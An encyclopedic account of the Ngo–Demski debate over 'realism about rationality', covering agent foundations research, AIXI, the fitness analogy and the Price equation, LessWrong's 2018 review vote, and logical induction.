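# Abram Demski and Richard Ngo on "Realism about rationality"

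## Ngo's 2018 post and the research it questioned

"Realism about rationality" is the view that intelligence has an exact theory that people could discover, much as physicists discovered exact laws of motion. Richard Ngo, who later worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, introduced the phrase in *Realism about rationality* (2018), a short essay he posted that September on his blog and on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. Ngo did not hold the view, but he thought that many people in AI safety did, and that his doubts about it led to his doubts about a kind of research they valued. Abram Demski did that research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He replied briefly in 2018 and at length about a year later, and several other researchers joined the discussion.

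### Agent foundations in 2018

The research is called agent foundations. It is theoretical work on what it is to reason, decide and pursue goals, and its researchers hope it will help make advanced AI safe. Much of it began at MIRI. A common starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power, and its definition places the agent outside the world it acts on, whereas a real machine is part of its world and much smaller than it. In October 2018, Demski and his MIRI colleague Scott Garrabrant described the puzzles that follow from this difference in "Embedded Agents".

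One of the puzzles is that, under ordinary probability theory, anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic should immediately be certain of everything that follows from them, yet nobody can tell at a glance whether some hundred-digit number is prime. Logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and others at MIRI published in 2016, assigns probabilities to such statements before anyone has proved them and improves those probabilities over time. Another puzzle, in decision theory, is that an agent choosing between two actions has to consider what would happen if it took each, but it is unclear what this means for a program whose code already determines its choice.

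The case that this research would make AI safer was indirect. According to a statement quoted in *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, MIRI expected the problems "to help in a gestalt way with many different known failure modes". On this view, if researchers understood reasoning about "what would happen if", they would better understand the first general AI systems and could then more easily build systems that do not deceive people and whose goals do not drift. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the same case by analogy in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue of October 2018 about people who want to send a rocket to the Moon but have no theory of gravity.

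### Momentum and fitness

Ngo's argument starts from momentum, evolutionary fitness and intelligence, three properties that scientists use to describe and predict things. Momentum is mass times velocity, *p* = *mv*, so physicists can calculate it from two measurements. They can also prove things about it, for example that the total momentum of a closed system stays constant.

Fitness, or how well an organism or gene does at leaving descendants, matters as much to biology as momentum does to physics. Yet no biologist can write a short equation for an animal's fitness in terms of simpler traits. Ngo did not expect further research to produce one, because an organism's fitness depends on its whole body, all its genes and its environment. Even a single gene's fitness depends on the rest of the genome and the environment. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a child against malaria,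 which is a large advantage where malaria is common and none where it is absent, while two copies cause serious disease.

A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks that intelligence is more like momentum. Ngo thought it more like fitness.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, objected in the comments that fitness can be defined perfectly well as the expected number of descendants, and that biologists routinely study it with mathematical models. Ngo replied that intelligence can be defined in the same way, as expected performance on a broad range of tasks, but that this only provides a way to measure it. He clarified that he was asking for a model, built from more basic parts, of how intelligence works or should work. He conceded that computational learning theory, the mathematics of how well an algorithm can generalise from samples, counts as evidence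 for realism, but added that, as far as he knew, it had played no important part in the success of deep learning.

For a similar reason, he did not accept AIXI as the simple, powerful theory that realists hope for. AIXI covers intelligent behaviour in roughly the way physics covers biology. Animals obey physical laws, but someone who knows only those laws knows almost nothing about animals.

### The nine ideas

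Ngo listed nine ideas that seem natural to someone with this mindset. He did not claim that all nine were false, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

Two of the ideas concern intelligence itself. One is that a simple yet powerful framework describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general. The other is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people across most mental work, will very likely be an "agent", meaning a system that chooses its actions to reach its goals.

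Three concern belief:

- Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity are foundational for the theory of knowledge. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and the Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Together they turn "prefer the simpler explanation" into a formula.
- Given certain evidence, there is an objectively right degree of confidence to have in a claim, even for a thinker with limited computing power.
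- Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to humans. By this theorem, if two ideally rational people start from the same prior probabilities, and each one's present opinion is common knowledge between them, the two opinions must be equal.

Commenters discussed a case in which Yudkowsky cited Aumann's theorem at a party. A man had proposed that they agree to disagree about religion and AI, and Yudkowsky told him that the theorem didn't allow it. One commenter found this ridiculous, since the theorem is about perfect reasoners and neither man was one. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor, quoted his earlier doubt that two people could pool all their knowledge just by repeatedly exchanging degrees of belief.

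The other four ideas are about choice and value. A realist finds it natural that there is an "ideal" decision theory, a single correct rule for choosing. Contradictory preferences or beliefs also seem really bad to Ngo's realist, even in someone who never suffers for them and is very good at avoiding money pumps and Dutch books, the forms of exploitation usually cited against such contradictions. In a money pump, a person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples pays a little for each swap and ends up poorer with the same fruit. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person with inconsistent beliefs will accept, though together they guarantee a loss. To the realist, morality also looks quite like mathematics, with some kinds of moral reasoning simply correct. Finally, the realist thinks "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) is well defined. This is Yudkowsky's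 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want after an idealised process of reflection. It works only if the outcome does not depend much on arbitrary details, such as the order in which people hear the arguments.

Yudkowsky described a related outlook, which he holds, in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, also from 2018. A toolbox thinker uses many methods and distrusts anyone who talks of a single optimal way. A law thinker will call a path optimal even if no algorithm that anyone could run would find it. This position is more careful than some of the nine Ngo listed, because it separates whether an ideal exists from whether anyone can follow it.

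### Why Ngo doubted it

Given the record of mathematics in science, Ngo was "quite optimistic" about using it to describe things in general. He was less optimistic about using it to describe intelligent thought, whereas a realist would be more optimistic. His main reason was that human and animal brains are messy, as are the concepts and inferences that people use. Neural networks, the closest artificial copy of intelligence then available, are messy too.

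Ngo acknowledged that human intelligence copes with a vast range of problems that evolution never prepared it for, which counts against his view because it suggests some underlying general principle. He answered that an animal can also thrive in a new environment, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a neat formula. This undercuts the inference from generality to a formula, but gives no independent reason to think that intelligence lacks one.

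One commenter, whom the post had persuaded, offered a better argument for Ngo's side. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices is short and takes about *n*³ steps. Methods that take about *n*^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those near *n*^2.4 are far more so. If the best algorithms for a clean mathematical problem are this complicated, the best algorithms for thinking could be worse. Kosoy replied that mathematicians can still hope to prove how hard matrix multiplication is, and even that methods must become more complex as they get faster, if that turns out to be true. Kosoy expects this kind of understanding of intelligence. The reply seems right, but a theory of how hard thinking is may reveal little about any particular thinker.

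Another reader defended the realist mindset with an example from astronomy. The reader argued that people who insisted planets follow a simple rule were wrong at first, when they proposed circles, but their successors found the real rule, while those who thought nature too complicated lacked the energy to keep looking. Ngo accepted the example, but he expected experiment to get further than elegant equations for sociologists asking what makes people happy or investors asking what makes start-ups succeed. He said that turning first to physics when the topic is intelligence was a very good example of the realist mindset.

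He also proposed testing a common model of people by extending it beyond everyday life. People predict one another tolerably well by treating each person as a consistent agent with beliefs and goals. The model could be extended to a far smarter agent with the same beliefs and goals, or to a theory of morality based entirely on satisfying them. This could be like using Newton's physics in place of Einstein's, where the errors are tiny except in extreme cases, or like cavemen using their physical intuitions to reason about outer space, where the approach is wrong from the start. Both kinds of model work in everyday life, so everyday success doesn't show which kind this one is.

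Ngo used a second thought experiment to question the consistent-agent picture. Psychologists often compare the mind to a rider trying to steer an elephant, where the rider is slow, deliberate thought and the elephant is quick, automatic thought. Most people identify with the rider. Ngo asked the reader to identify with the elephant instead, and to see the rider as mostly inventing justifications afterwards and occasionally doing some useful maths. He thought this view was at least as sensible, and under it the question of what "you" would want on reflection becomes much less clear.

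The essay grew out of Ngo's conversation with a friend about morality. Ngo had said that evolution left people with a jumble of intuitions, so it is fine if some of them contradict each other. The friend compared this to having an intuition that 51, which is 3 × 17, is prime and adopting it as an axiom. Ngo thought morality was more like taste in food. People may also want their tastes to be consistent, but may ignore that preference when the tastes are strong. The friend then argued that the contradiction would break the thinking of a mind running on a brain orders of magnitude larger. Ngo answered that a much smarter agent could still be as oddly modular as humans are, so describing it as having "beliefs" would be a very rough approximation. He also thought it plausible that there is "no canonical way" to scale a person up.

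Asking what someone would want if they were much wiser assumes that there is one natural way of making them wiser. If there are several, and they lead to different values, the question has no answer until somebody picks one. The same problem applies to CEV, which extrapolates the values of everyone at once.

Ngo called the essay an attempt "to vaguely gesture at vague intuitions" and wrote that its main purpose was to explain his position, not to justify it. He was happy that some people worked on AI safety from the realist mindset, and could imagine adopting it himself. He wanted people to notice the assumption because the LessWrong community tends to attract people who already share it.

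### The nominations and the vote

LessWrong ran its first annual review in the winter of 2019–20, covering posts from 2018. The organisers wanted to offset the pull of whatever is popular at the moment, and to record what the community thought of controversial posts after at least a year. Nominations began in November 2019, and a post needed two nominations to go forward. Reviewers were still writing in the second week of January 2020, and the results were out by the end of the month.

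Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, nominated Ngo's post because it named a common crux between him and MIRI. A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's position in a dispute. Shah found it far easier to use the phrase than to have another endless debate about whether everything approximates AIXI. In an interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he seemed to have less faith than MIRI in crisp formalisations of intelligence and more trust in AI researchers to fix problems as they arise. The argument with MIRI continued for years. A published series of conversations from late 2021 includes a long debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky and ends with one between Shah and Yudkowsky.

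Daniel Filan, a former MIRI intern, nominated the post, though he naturally thought in the way it criticised. He valued it for giving that way of thinking a short name and for raising the possibility that it was mistaken. He wished that Ngo had been more precise and had argued for or against the view, and found it curious that Ngo had described the position he rejected rather than his own. Ngo answered that his own position was mostly a default, since most things can't be formalised. Filan replied that atheism is a default of the same kind, and people still write essays defending it. That seems fair, because Ngo's essay relies heavily on its choice of default.

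For evidence on both sides, Filan pointed to "How Intelligible Is Intelligence?" (2010), a report by Anna Salamon, Stephen Rayhawk and János Kramár that Ngo had not seen when he wrote his post. The three asked how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, and how far they have to consist of many special-case solutions. They connected the answer to forecasts, such as whether human-level AI would come from a conceptual breakthrough and so arrive with little warning.

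Demski used the review to deny that realism was his crux, and Ngo responded by redefining the term. Ben Pace reported in *2018 Review* that 59 of 430 eligible members had voted on 75 posts. "Embedded Agents" came first with a score of 209, and "The Rocket Alignment Problem" second with 183. Ngo's essay did poorly, missing both the top fifteen and the top ten of the twenty posts about AI. A post in which Shah attacked a popular argument for expecting AI systems to pursue goals made both lists, so voters were not simply siding with MIRI.

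The low placing is weak evidence about what the community thought of Ngo's idea. Each voter had 500 points, and the number of points a vote required rose steeply with its weight. One person used 465 points on a single vote of −30 against Ngo's essay. In the thread *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, a reader suspected that the software had inflated a plain "No", but an organiser explained that a lone "No" could reach −6 at most, so the voter must have chosen −30 deliberately. According to *2018 Review*, a change of 10 to 15 in a post's score was enough to move it about ten places. On that estimate, this one vote may have lowered the essay by twenty places or more.

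## Demski's case that the research does not need an exact theory

In a short first reply to Ngo in 2018, Demski said that realism might be a crux for many people but did not seem to be one for him. He did not think there was a true rationality "out there in the world", or a true decision theory, or even a true notion of intelligence. He worked on agent foundations because something still confused him after he had given up those ideas. He added that AI safety work looked "fairly hopeless" while people were so confused about whatever words like "intelligence" and "agency" describe.

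Demski therefore shared much of Ngo's doubt but still supported the research. MIRI calls his motive deconfusion. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, cite his comment as an example of this argument. They explain that people were once badly confused about infinity, or about how animals came to exist, until someone found a coherent way to think about it. For example, the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, yet the two can be paired off with nothing left over, and before the nineteenth century mathematicians had no good account of how both could be true. Deconfusion need not produce an exact theory of agency, or any final theory, because researchers who are merely much less confused may be able to design safer systems. Demski's comment asserts that safety work is hopeless without deconfusion but gives no argument for this.

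Other people at MIRI gave similar reasons. *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020) quotes Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares alongside Demski. (HRAD, or "highly reliable agent designs", is another name for much of agent foundations.) But MIRI's staff seemed to argue differently elsewhere, so riceissa was not confident that deconfusion was their main reason.

### The 2020 review

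By the time of LessWrong's review, Demski's comment was the most upvoted reply to the essay, which somewhat surprised him. He wrote then that he hadn't liked the essay and thought it described a straw man, and that people who thought realism was their crux were probably mistaken. He agreed that something like realism about rationality exists, but thought Ngo had failed to identify it, mainly because it wasn't clear what "realism" meant.

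Demski began by agreeing with Ngo that rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, and said MIRI's researchers generally thought so too. He took this view despite thinking that fitness is even less exact than Ngo had said. One animal starts life nearer to food than another, so each in effect has its own environment and is selected on different criteria. If pressed, Demski said, a biologist would have to admit that an organism's fitness function does not exist.

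Demski then argued that not much depends on how real rationality is. Anyone constructing a theory of rationality should know what kind of thing the theory is about, but people may need the theory whatever the answer is. Evolutionary biologists consider fitness very important, but don't seem to care much exactly how real it is. In Demski's analogy, MIRI's researchers are telling biologists that they should want to invent evolution, because animals resemble each other in ways that need explaining. Their critics are answering that biologists don't need to know about evolution. If the analogy holds, showing that rationality is like fitness isn't enough to dismiss agent foundations. Demski thought it quite plausible that Ngo's essay had made the discussion worse by convincing many people that the realism question was the crux.

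The analogy with Darwin's theory removes a reason to doubt the research, but it doesn't justify confidence in it, because it assumes that there is a comparable theory of agency to find.

Readers also questioned whether Demski could speak for MIRI. One asked whether Yudkowsky's "law thinking" implied that intelligence is lawful in the way momentum is. Another answered that on most readings "lawful" describes fitness about as well. Shah suspected that Demski was less of a realist than others around MIRI. Demski replied that some of them seemed even less realist than he was. The reader who had asked about law thinking also used the argument from confusion against MIRI, saying that deconfusion is valuable but that MIRI's researchers seemed more confused than average.

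### Fitness, evolution and the Price equation

Shah objected that Demski had discussed fitness throughout and then switched to evolution in the last step. Shah did not dispute that biologists need natural selection and genetics, which are part of evolutionary theory, but he doubted the value of knowing what makes particular animals fit. In his version of the critics' reply, they grant that what makes animals fit is a fascinating question, but tell someone who wants to understand antidepressants to study what happens when an animal takes one.

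Ben Pace thought Shah was underrating evolution. Before Darwin, people saw a world full of strange creatures, and afterwards they knew that a process of small steps towards more reproduction had shaped every part of them. Pace compared them to a programmer who has to improve a huge mass of odd code and learns which company wrote it, why, and how. Shah answered that this insight would have had little influence without the mathematics of selection and the theory of genes, which make very precise predictions. Pace replied that nobody would have found the mathematics without the insight. Shah was imagining biology without its mathematics because he understood Demski to expect that rationality would never acquire mathematics that made accurate predictions about real systems.

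Demski said he had considered writing "fitness" but had chosen "evolution" on purpose. By calling rationality as real as fitness, he meant that "there's a theory of evolution out there". He thought the reality of fitness depended largely on the theory around it, and that without that theory, an organism's fitness function would be a kind of irrelevant abstraction.

Filan didn't see why anyone was treating evolution as inexact, and pointed to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. When offspring inherit the trait unchanged, it reduces to

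change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait and *w* is its number of offspring. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures how much the two vary together. It equals the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of their averages.

Suppose half a population has some trait (*z* = 1) and leaves three offspring each (*w* = 3), while the other half lacks it (*z* = 0) and leaves one each (*w* = 1). Three of every four offspring then have the trait, so its share rises from 0.50 to 0.75. In the equation, the average of *w* × *z* is 1.5, the average of *w* is 2 and the average of *z* is 0.5. The covariance is therefore 1.5 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.5, and dividing by 2, the average of *w*, gives a rise of 0.25, which matches the count.

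The equation is exact because it follows from the definitions by algebra. For the same reason, it doesn't explain why half the population leaves three offspring each. To predict later generations, a biologist has to assume something about future fitness. If the numbers stay at three and one, the trait's share reaches 0.90 in the next generation, but it may not if the trait helps only while it is rare. Ngo was right that fitness has no simple formula, but the theory that uses fitness can still be exact. Filan called it a theory that is easy to put into mathematics but has some inputs that are hard to specify. Shah accepted this and agreed that anyone who can estimate fitness well can get accurate predictions from the equation.

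The example supports Demski's case because it shows that a theory can be mathematical even when its central concept is messy. Decision theory looks somewhat similar, since its standard rule determines exactly which action is best once each outcome has a probability and a value. But a biologist can at least count an animal's offspring, while it is much less clear how to infer probabilities and values from a real AI system.

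Shah had also argued from history that physics has helped people make big things far more than the study of fitness has. Demski thought this had more to do with timescales than with how real the subjects are. Astronomy is very exact but has few industrial uses, while the biology behind medicine is about as messy as fitness and has many. Understanding fitness would matter a great deal to people who sent out ships to seed nearby planets with life, because over geological time the organisms would evolve in ways that surprised anyone who didn't understand selection. He concluded that people should ask whether a theory of rationality is the sort of thing that applies to building intelligent machines, rather than try to infer its usefulness from its exactness.

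### Building an agent and predicting one

Kosoy thought the comparison between momentum and fitness made little sense, because a concept doesn't have to be crisp to appear in a mathematical model. Even momentum is not always well defined. In general relativity, it is defined only in a spacetime that becomes flat at great distances, and real spacetime doesn't. "Atom", "fitness" and "demand" are fuzzier still, and scientists use all three in successful models. Kosoy also endorsed the position that Demski had called a straw man, at least for some aspects of rationality.

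In reply, Demski tried to work out what Ngo's scale measured. He imagined a spectrum running from physics through chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences to the humanities. Almost everything on it is real, he argued, and so are tables and chairs, even though no precise equations describe them. He therefore suggested separating how real a thing is from how well mathematics can model it. He expected mathematics to model agency about as well as it models fitness.

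Demski then noticed that "modelling agency exactly" could mean two things. One is knowing how to build an agent from the ground up. He believed people would eventually be able to do this, and said one could see it as an entirely precise mathematical model of rationality. He borrowed Yudkowsky's image of making rationality, as he remembered it, out of pasta and rubber bands. Rice and Manheim trace the image to a 2006 essay, where the materials are toothpicks and rubber bands.

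It could also mean understanding rational agents well enough to predict "in broad strokes" what one would do before building and running it. Demski called this the important thing, and expected such models to be significantly more approximate, because nobody can be sure exactly what a learning system will learn on a complex problem. A programmer might know every line of a program that learns chess by playing against itself and still not know which openings it will prefer. Demski could see how Ngo might interpret MIRI's statements about building agents as very strong claims about predicting them.

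The distinction complicates Demski's denial of realism, because he expected an exact theory of how to make an agent and denied only that it would give exact predictions of what agents do. Elsewhere in the discussion, he conceded that he believed something "kind of like" realism about rationality.

Kosoy went further, saying it seemed almost a tautology that nobody can predict an agent accurately without running it, because any algorithm that predicts the agent accurately can count as an instance of it. Another commenter called this plainly false, since a person can read a short program that computes Fibonacci numbers and know what it will do without running it. Kosoy answered that this works only in special cases. People can predict some properties of an agent, and Kosoy hoped they would eventually prove safety guarantees for advanced AI. But matching the output of a powerful optimiser usually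 takes a similar algorithm with similar resources, a worse algorithm with more resources, or a better algorithm with fewer.

Rice and Manheim restate Demski's distinction in the language of logic. To build an agent from the ground up, researchers need a theory under which there exists at least one advanced AI system they understand well. To predict agents, they need a theory that works for all such systems, including machine-learned ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. In this version, prediction is the harder aim and needs the more precise theory, whereas Demski expected the models for prediction to be looser. Rice and Manheim acknowledge that they may have changed his meaning, and they seem to have done so, because Demski was writing about rational agents in the abstract, a narrower subject than arbitrary programs.

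Few of those who answered riceissa supported the harder aim. Kosoy thought it too ambitious, because analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable. Bensinger did not think anyone could achieve it in the critical period when AGI is new. John Wentworth, another researcher working on theories of agency, said it was his main goal and that he expected the problem to be directly solvable.

If Demski's two kinds of model are separate, the first may not help with the second. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* interprets him as claiming that it would help, because people who know how to build an agent would be better at making rough predictions about AI systems in general. The page also raises the worry that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to systems built without it. This is a serious objection to Demski's position because machine learning produces such systems.

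### Electromagnetism, population genetics and liberalism

One reader wanted to see Demski debate Filan, so Filan set out his views. He expected there to be a neat mathematical theory of ideal rationality that would be relevant in practice to building rational agents. He also expected there to be a theory of bounded rationality that was about as neat as electromagnetism. Bounded rationality is good reasoning with limited time, memory and computing power. He noted that even electromagnetism needs materials science to supply facts such as a substance's permittivity, which describes how the substance responds to an electric field.

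Filan then listed what he would do differently if he learned that he was wrong. He would be less interested in AIXI and the theory of learning, and more interested in experiments on deep learning. He would have less hope for an ideal decision theory, and would look for some higher-level subject that mathematics described better. His own research relied on a related but distinct belief, that rational agents in the real world are likely to have an orderly internal structure that people can understand. He later marked the comment as no longer endorsed.

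Demski asked why it should matter so much whether rationality is as real as electromagnetism or only as real as fitness. He suspected that Ngo would have come much closer to a crux by contrasting momentum with the bystander effect, the social psychology finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Fitness is a poor example of something that resists mathematics. Evolutionary models make false assumptions, such as perfectly separate generations and perfectly random mating, and no biologist would try to model every detail. But biologists can make these models more and more realistic, and Demski expected the same of theories of agency.

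Demski had two reasons for not expecting a theory as neat as electromagnetism. First, AIXI measures simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be enormous, so with an awkward enough language AIXI can start out strongly favouring absurd hypotheses. Second, he thought any theory of bounded rationality more practical than logical induction must depend on hardware. For example, to check whether a string of *n* letters reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with two tapes needs about *n* steps, and one with a single tape needs about *n*². A theory of what a given machine can work out by tomorrow would have to account for such differences, which logical induction can ignore.

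The argument from hardware seems the weaker of the two. Electromagnetism is still a neat theory even though engineers have to measure permittivity, and a theory of bounded rationality could likewise take a description of the hardware as an input. Filan hoped for something like this, with the available computation specified more precisely than "polynomial in some input". The choice of language is a harder problem because nobody can measure which language is right, and Filan admitted that this troubled him. Demski took Filan's answer as a sign of a large disagreement about how subjective a theory of rationality should be, a question that might be partly separate from how real rationality is.

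Demski asked what Filan imagined the world would be like if realism were false. Filan had in mind a world where useful theories of rationality could be only about as precise as theories of liberalism, or as explanations of why England had an industrial revolution when it did. Demski did not think the world was like that, but agreed that living in such a world would make a big difference to the choices on Filan's list. He was comfortable with a theory as inexact as evolutionary biology, but would have had to reconsider his claim that little depends on realism if the best available theory were as inexact as political philosophy.

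Filan was less of a realist on the narrower comparison than he had sounded. He was unsure whether a theory of rationality would end up resembling electromagnetism or population genetics, the mathematical study of how genes spread, and he thought the gap between those two was smaller than the one he had been considering. He also felt that the others were holding him to a claim he hadn't made. He had said that he tended to fall into a certain pattern of thinking, and people had asked what it was a crux for, as though it were a proposition.

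In his own review of Ngo's essay, Filan wrote that it was important that something like it existed, but that it was no longer "fit for purpose". He, Shah and Demski had spent a lot of effort on a disagreement that arose at least partly because they meant different things by realism. Shah took denying realism to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as real as the theory of liberalism, while Demski took it to mean that the theory would be about as real as population genetics. Filan leaned towards Shah's reading, but also thought that "realism about rationality" referred to something more like a mood than a proposition.

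## Ngo and Demski on whether perfect rationality makes sense

Ngo responded to Demski's review by trying to restate the mood his essay described as a proposition. He thought the review had exposed flaws in the essay, and he attributed some of the confusion to having conflated understanding how a thing functions with understanding its nature.

### How a thing functions and what it is

Ngo used electricity to explain the difference between knowing how something functions and knowing its nature. Someone who knows that current equals voltage divided by resistance can work out that a 9-volt battery drives 3 amps through a 3-ohm resistor, without any idea what electricity is. People who also know that electricity is by nature a flow of electrons can extend the theory to cases that look puzzling in terms of circuits alone. For example, a vacuum tube can pass current in only one direction because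 electrons escape from the heated plate at one end but not from the cold plate at the other. Ngo concluded that people can learn a lot about how something functions without knowing its nature, but that in the long run they need to know its nature to understand it really well.

He applied the same distinction to fitness. Biologists study how fitness functions when they look at what hearts and circulatory systems contribute to it, or perhaps prove something about the best way to wire up nerves. They learned its nature when they replaced a rough idea about the number and quality of an animal's offspring with a concept tied mathematically to how common each gene variant is. Similarly, studying how intelligence functions might look like a mixture of cognitive science and machine learning.

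Ngo had thought MIRI was trying to find out how intelligence works. He gathered from Demski's review that MIRI first wanted to know what intelligence is, and he said Demski's objection to the essay made much more sense given that aim. In Demski's analogy, Darwin's theory had explained what fitness is.

### Perfect fitness

The concession left Ngo with a narrower objection about method. One way to study the nature of intelligence is to analyse mathematically what happens as intelligence increases without limit. Ngo put AIXI, logical induction and decision theory in this category, and compared them to Einstein's thought experiments about extreme speeds. He then asked whether someone could have discovered natural selection this way, by starting from a rough idea of fitness and imagining organisms that live arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many children. He wasn't sure. Malthus arguably did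 something similar when he studied how populations grow over the long term, but the main insights seem to have come from observing particular plants and animals.

Ngo did not think the extreme cases of fitness made sense, even given evolutionary theory. If the perfectly fit organism is the one with the most descendants, there isn't one, because any organism could have had one more. If it is the one best suited to its surroundings, the answer is different in a desert and on a reef. Ngo was therefore a realist about fitness but not about "perfect fitness", and he suspected that intelligence was similar. He thought some concepts, mostly those that nobody can formalise, become incoherent when people extrapolate them a long way. He thought even a successful theory of the nature of intelligence wouldn't make much sense at the limit, where MIRI seemed to be doing most of its work. The best way to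 find such a theory, in his view, was to study how intelligence functions.

This also explained the name. People can call one person more intelligent than another without believing in perfect intelligence, whereas talk of rationality usually assumes that there is a perfect version. Ngo proposed splitting his original idea into two hypotheses:

- "Intelligence is intelligible" concerns how lawlike the best description of how intelligence functions will turn out to be.
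- "Realism about rationality" concerns how well defined intelligence is in the limit, judged by the best understanding of its nature that people will ever reach.

A person can accept either without the other. Population genetics is fairly lawlike, and it has no perfect organism.

Ngo later added a note to the top of the essay, calling this comment a better summary of what he had meant. In the note, he describes the core disagreement slightly differently, as one about how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence reveals about the AGIs people are worried about. That seems the better question, because a limit can be well defined and still reveal little. For example, every chess position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, but this fact doesn't help predict which mistakes a strong player will make with five minutes on the clock.

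### Demski's reply

Demski shared some of Ngo's doubt about the limit of perfect rationality, and some of his suspicion that agent foundations had overemphasized it. He pointed to his own recent posts on "partial agency", which Ngo had already named as an exception. A partial agent pursues some of its effects on the world and ignores others. For instance, an election forecaster should adjust the forecast to fit the result without trying to influence the result. In the standard picture, an agent that ignores some routes to its goal falls short of the ideal, but Demski was treating such agents as a subject in their own right.

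But Demski strongly disagreed with Ngo's account of agent foundations. He said the field inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and its rule of maximising expected value. The field's work has been to treat this idea sceptically, break it down and fit it into the physical world.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the puzzles Demski and Garrabrant had described the year before, supports Demski, but it also shows why Ngo saw things differently. It contrasts Alexei, who like AIXI stands outside his world and tends not to reason about himself, with Emmy, who is part of hers. Demski and Garrabrant say they feel they really understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy in the same way. So although they reject AIXI as a description of a real agent, they still use it as a model of what understanding an agent would be like.

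Demski conceded that the field's results still needed absurd amounts of computing power. Reflective oracles, for example, require infinite computation. They are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. He said researchers had started with idealised rationality and were trying "to drag it down to Earth rather than the other way around", though he added that this picture felt a bit fake but somewhat useful. He was disappointed that his reply hadn't properly engaged with Ngo's distinction between function and nature.

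### Logical induction

Their clearest disagreement about a particular result was over logical induction. Ngo had listed it among the studies of the limit, but Demski thought its significant contribution was "absolutely about making rationality more bounded".

The 2016 paper by Garrabrant and others describes a kind of market in mathematical statements. Each day, every statement has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process slowly proves theorems, which rules out some ways of assigning true and false to the statements.

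The traders are computer programs that decide each day what to buy and sell. Each must be efficient, meaning that its running time is at most polynomial in the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum. The prices are a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Suppose the statement that some hundred-digit number is prime costs 0.30, and its negation costs 0.50. A trader buys one share of each for 0.80. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the pair will pay 1, and the trader has gained 0.20 without knowing whether the number is prime. If gaps of this size recur a thousand times, the trader gains 200, and if they recur for ever, its winnings have no limit. It has risked nothing, so this would be exploitation. The prices of a statement and its negation must therefore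 approach a total of 1. (If they add up to more than 1, a trader can sell both.)

The same argument shows that the prices come to reflect patterns. Suppose the market keeps charging 0.05 for statements of the form "this remote digit of π is a 7", and that no efficient program can find any pattern in those digits. About one in ten will be a 7, so a trader who keeps buying with small stakes profits until the price rises to about 0.10, which is a sensible probability for someone who hasn't had time to calculate the digit.

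Garrabrant and others also proved that such prices exist, by giving an algorithm that computes them. It combines the traders into one large trader, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The large trader can gain at most 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, so its total gain never exceeds 1. Suitable prices always exist because traders have to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change.

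Demski is right that this differs from AIXI in kind. The definition requires only that the prices keep improving until no efficient critic can profit from their mistakes forever, and it makes no mention of a perfect reasoner. Demski described this as a shift from an ideal that agents approach to an account "directly about how you improve".

However, the limits on computing apply to the traders, and the market has to outdo all of them, so the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantee also holds only in the long run. You could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because a finite run of errors can't give a trader unlimited winnings. Ngo's complaint about studying extremes therefore still applies in a different form. Each step of logical induction takes finite computation, unlike a step of AIXI, but the guarantee is about infinitely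 many steps.

### Whether a bad ideal can be repaired

Ngo liked the point that embedded agency is about boundedness, but he doubted the value of starting from an ideal. He argued that if the ideal is incoherent, making it more realistic won't achieve much. He thought that if AIXI isn't useful to study, AIXItl probably isn't either, though he admitted he knew almost nothing about AIXItl.

AIXItl is Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. It considers only programs up to some length *l* that run for at most some time *t* at each step. Among those proved never to overestimate their own future reward, it follows the one with the highest estimate. It does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits whose estimates can be proved sound in this way. The computation time per step is roughly *t* × 2^*l*. With programs of only 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, there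 are around 10^30 candidates, and a computer running a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action.

Demski didn't defend AIXItl, which he compared to stuffing "an uncomputable peg into a computable hole". He thought logical induction was a better way to get from the uncomputable to the computable, because it solved a new set of interesting problems in the process. Another LessWrong commenter, who regarded AIXI's unlimited computing power as cheating, proposed going in the opposite direction, starting from strictly finite computation and passing to the limit only at the last step.

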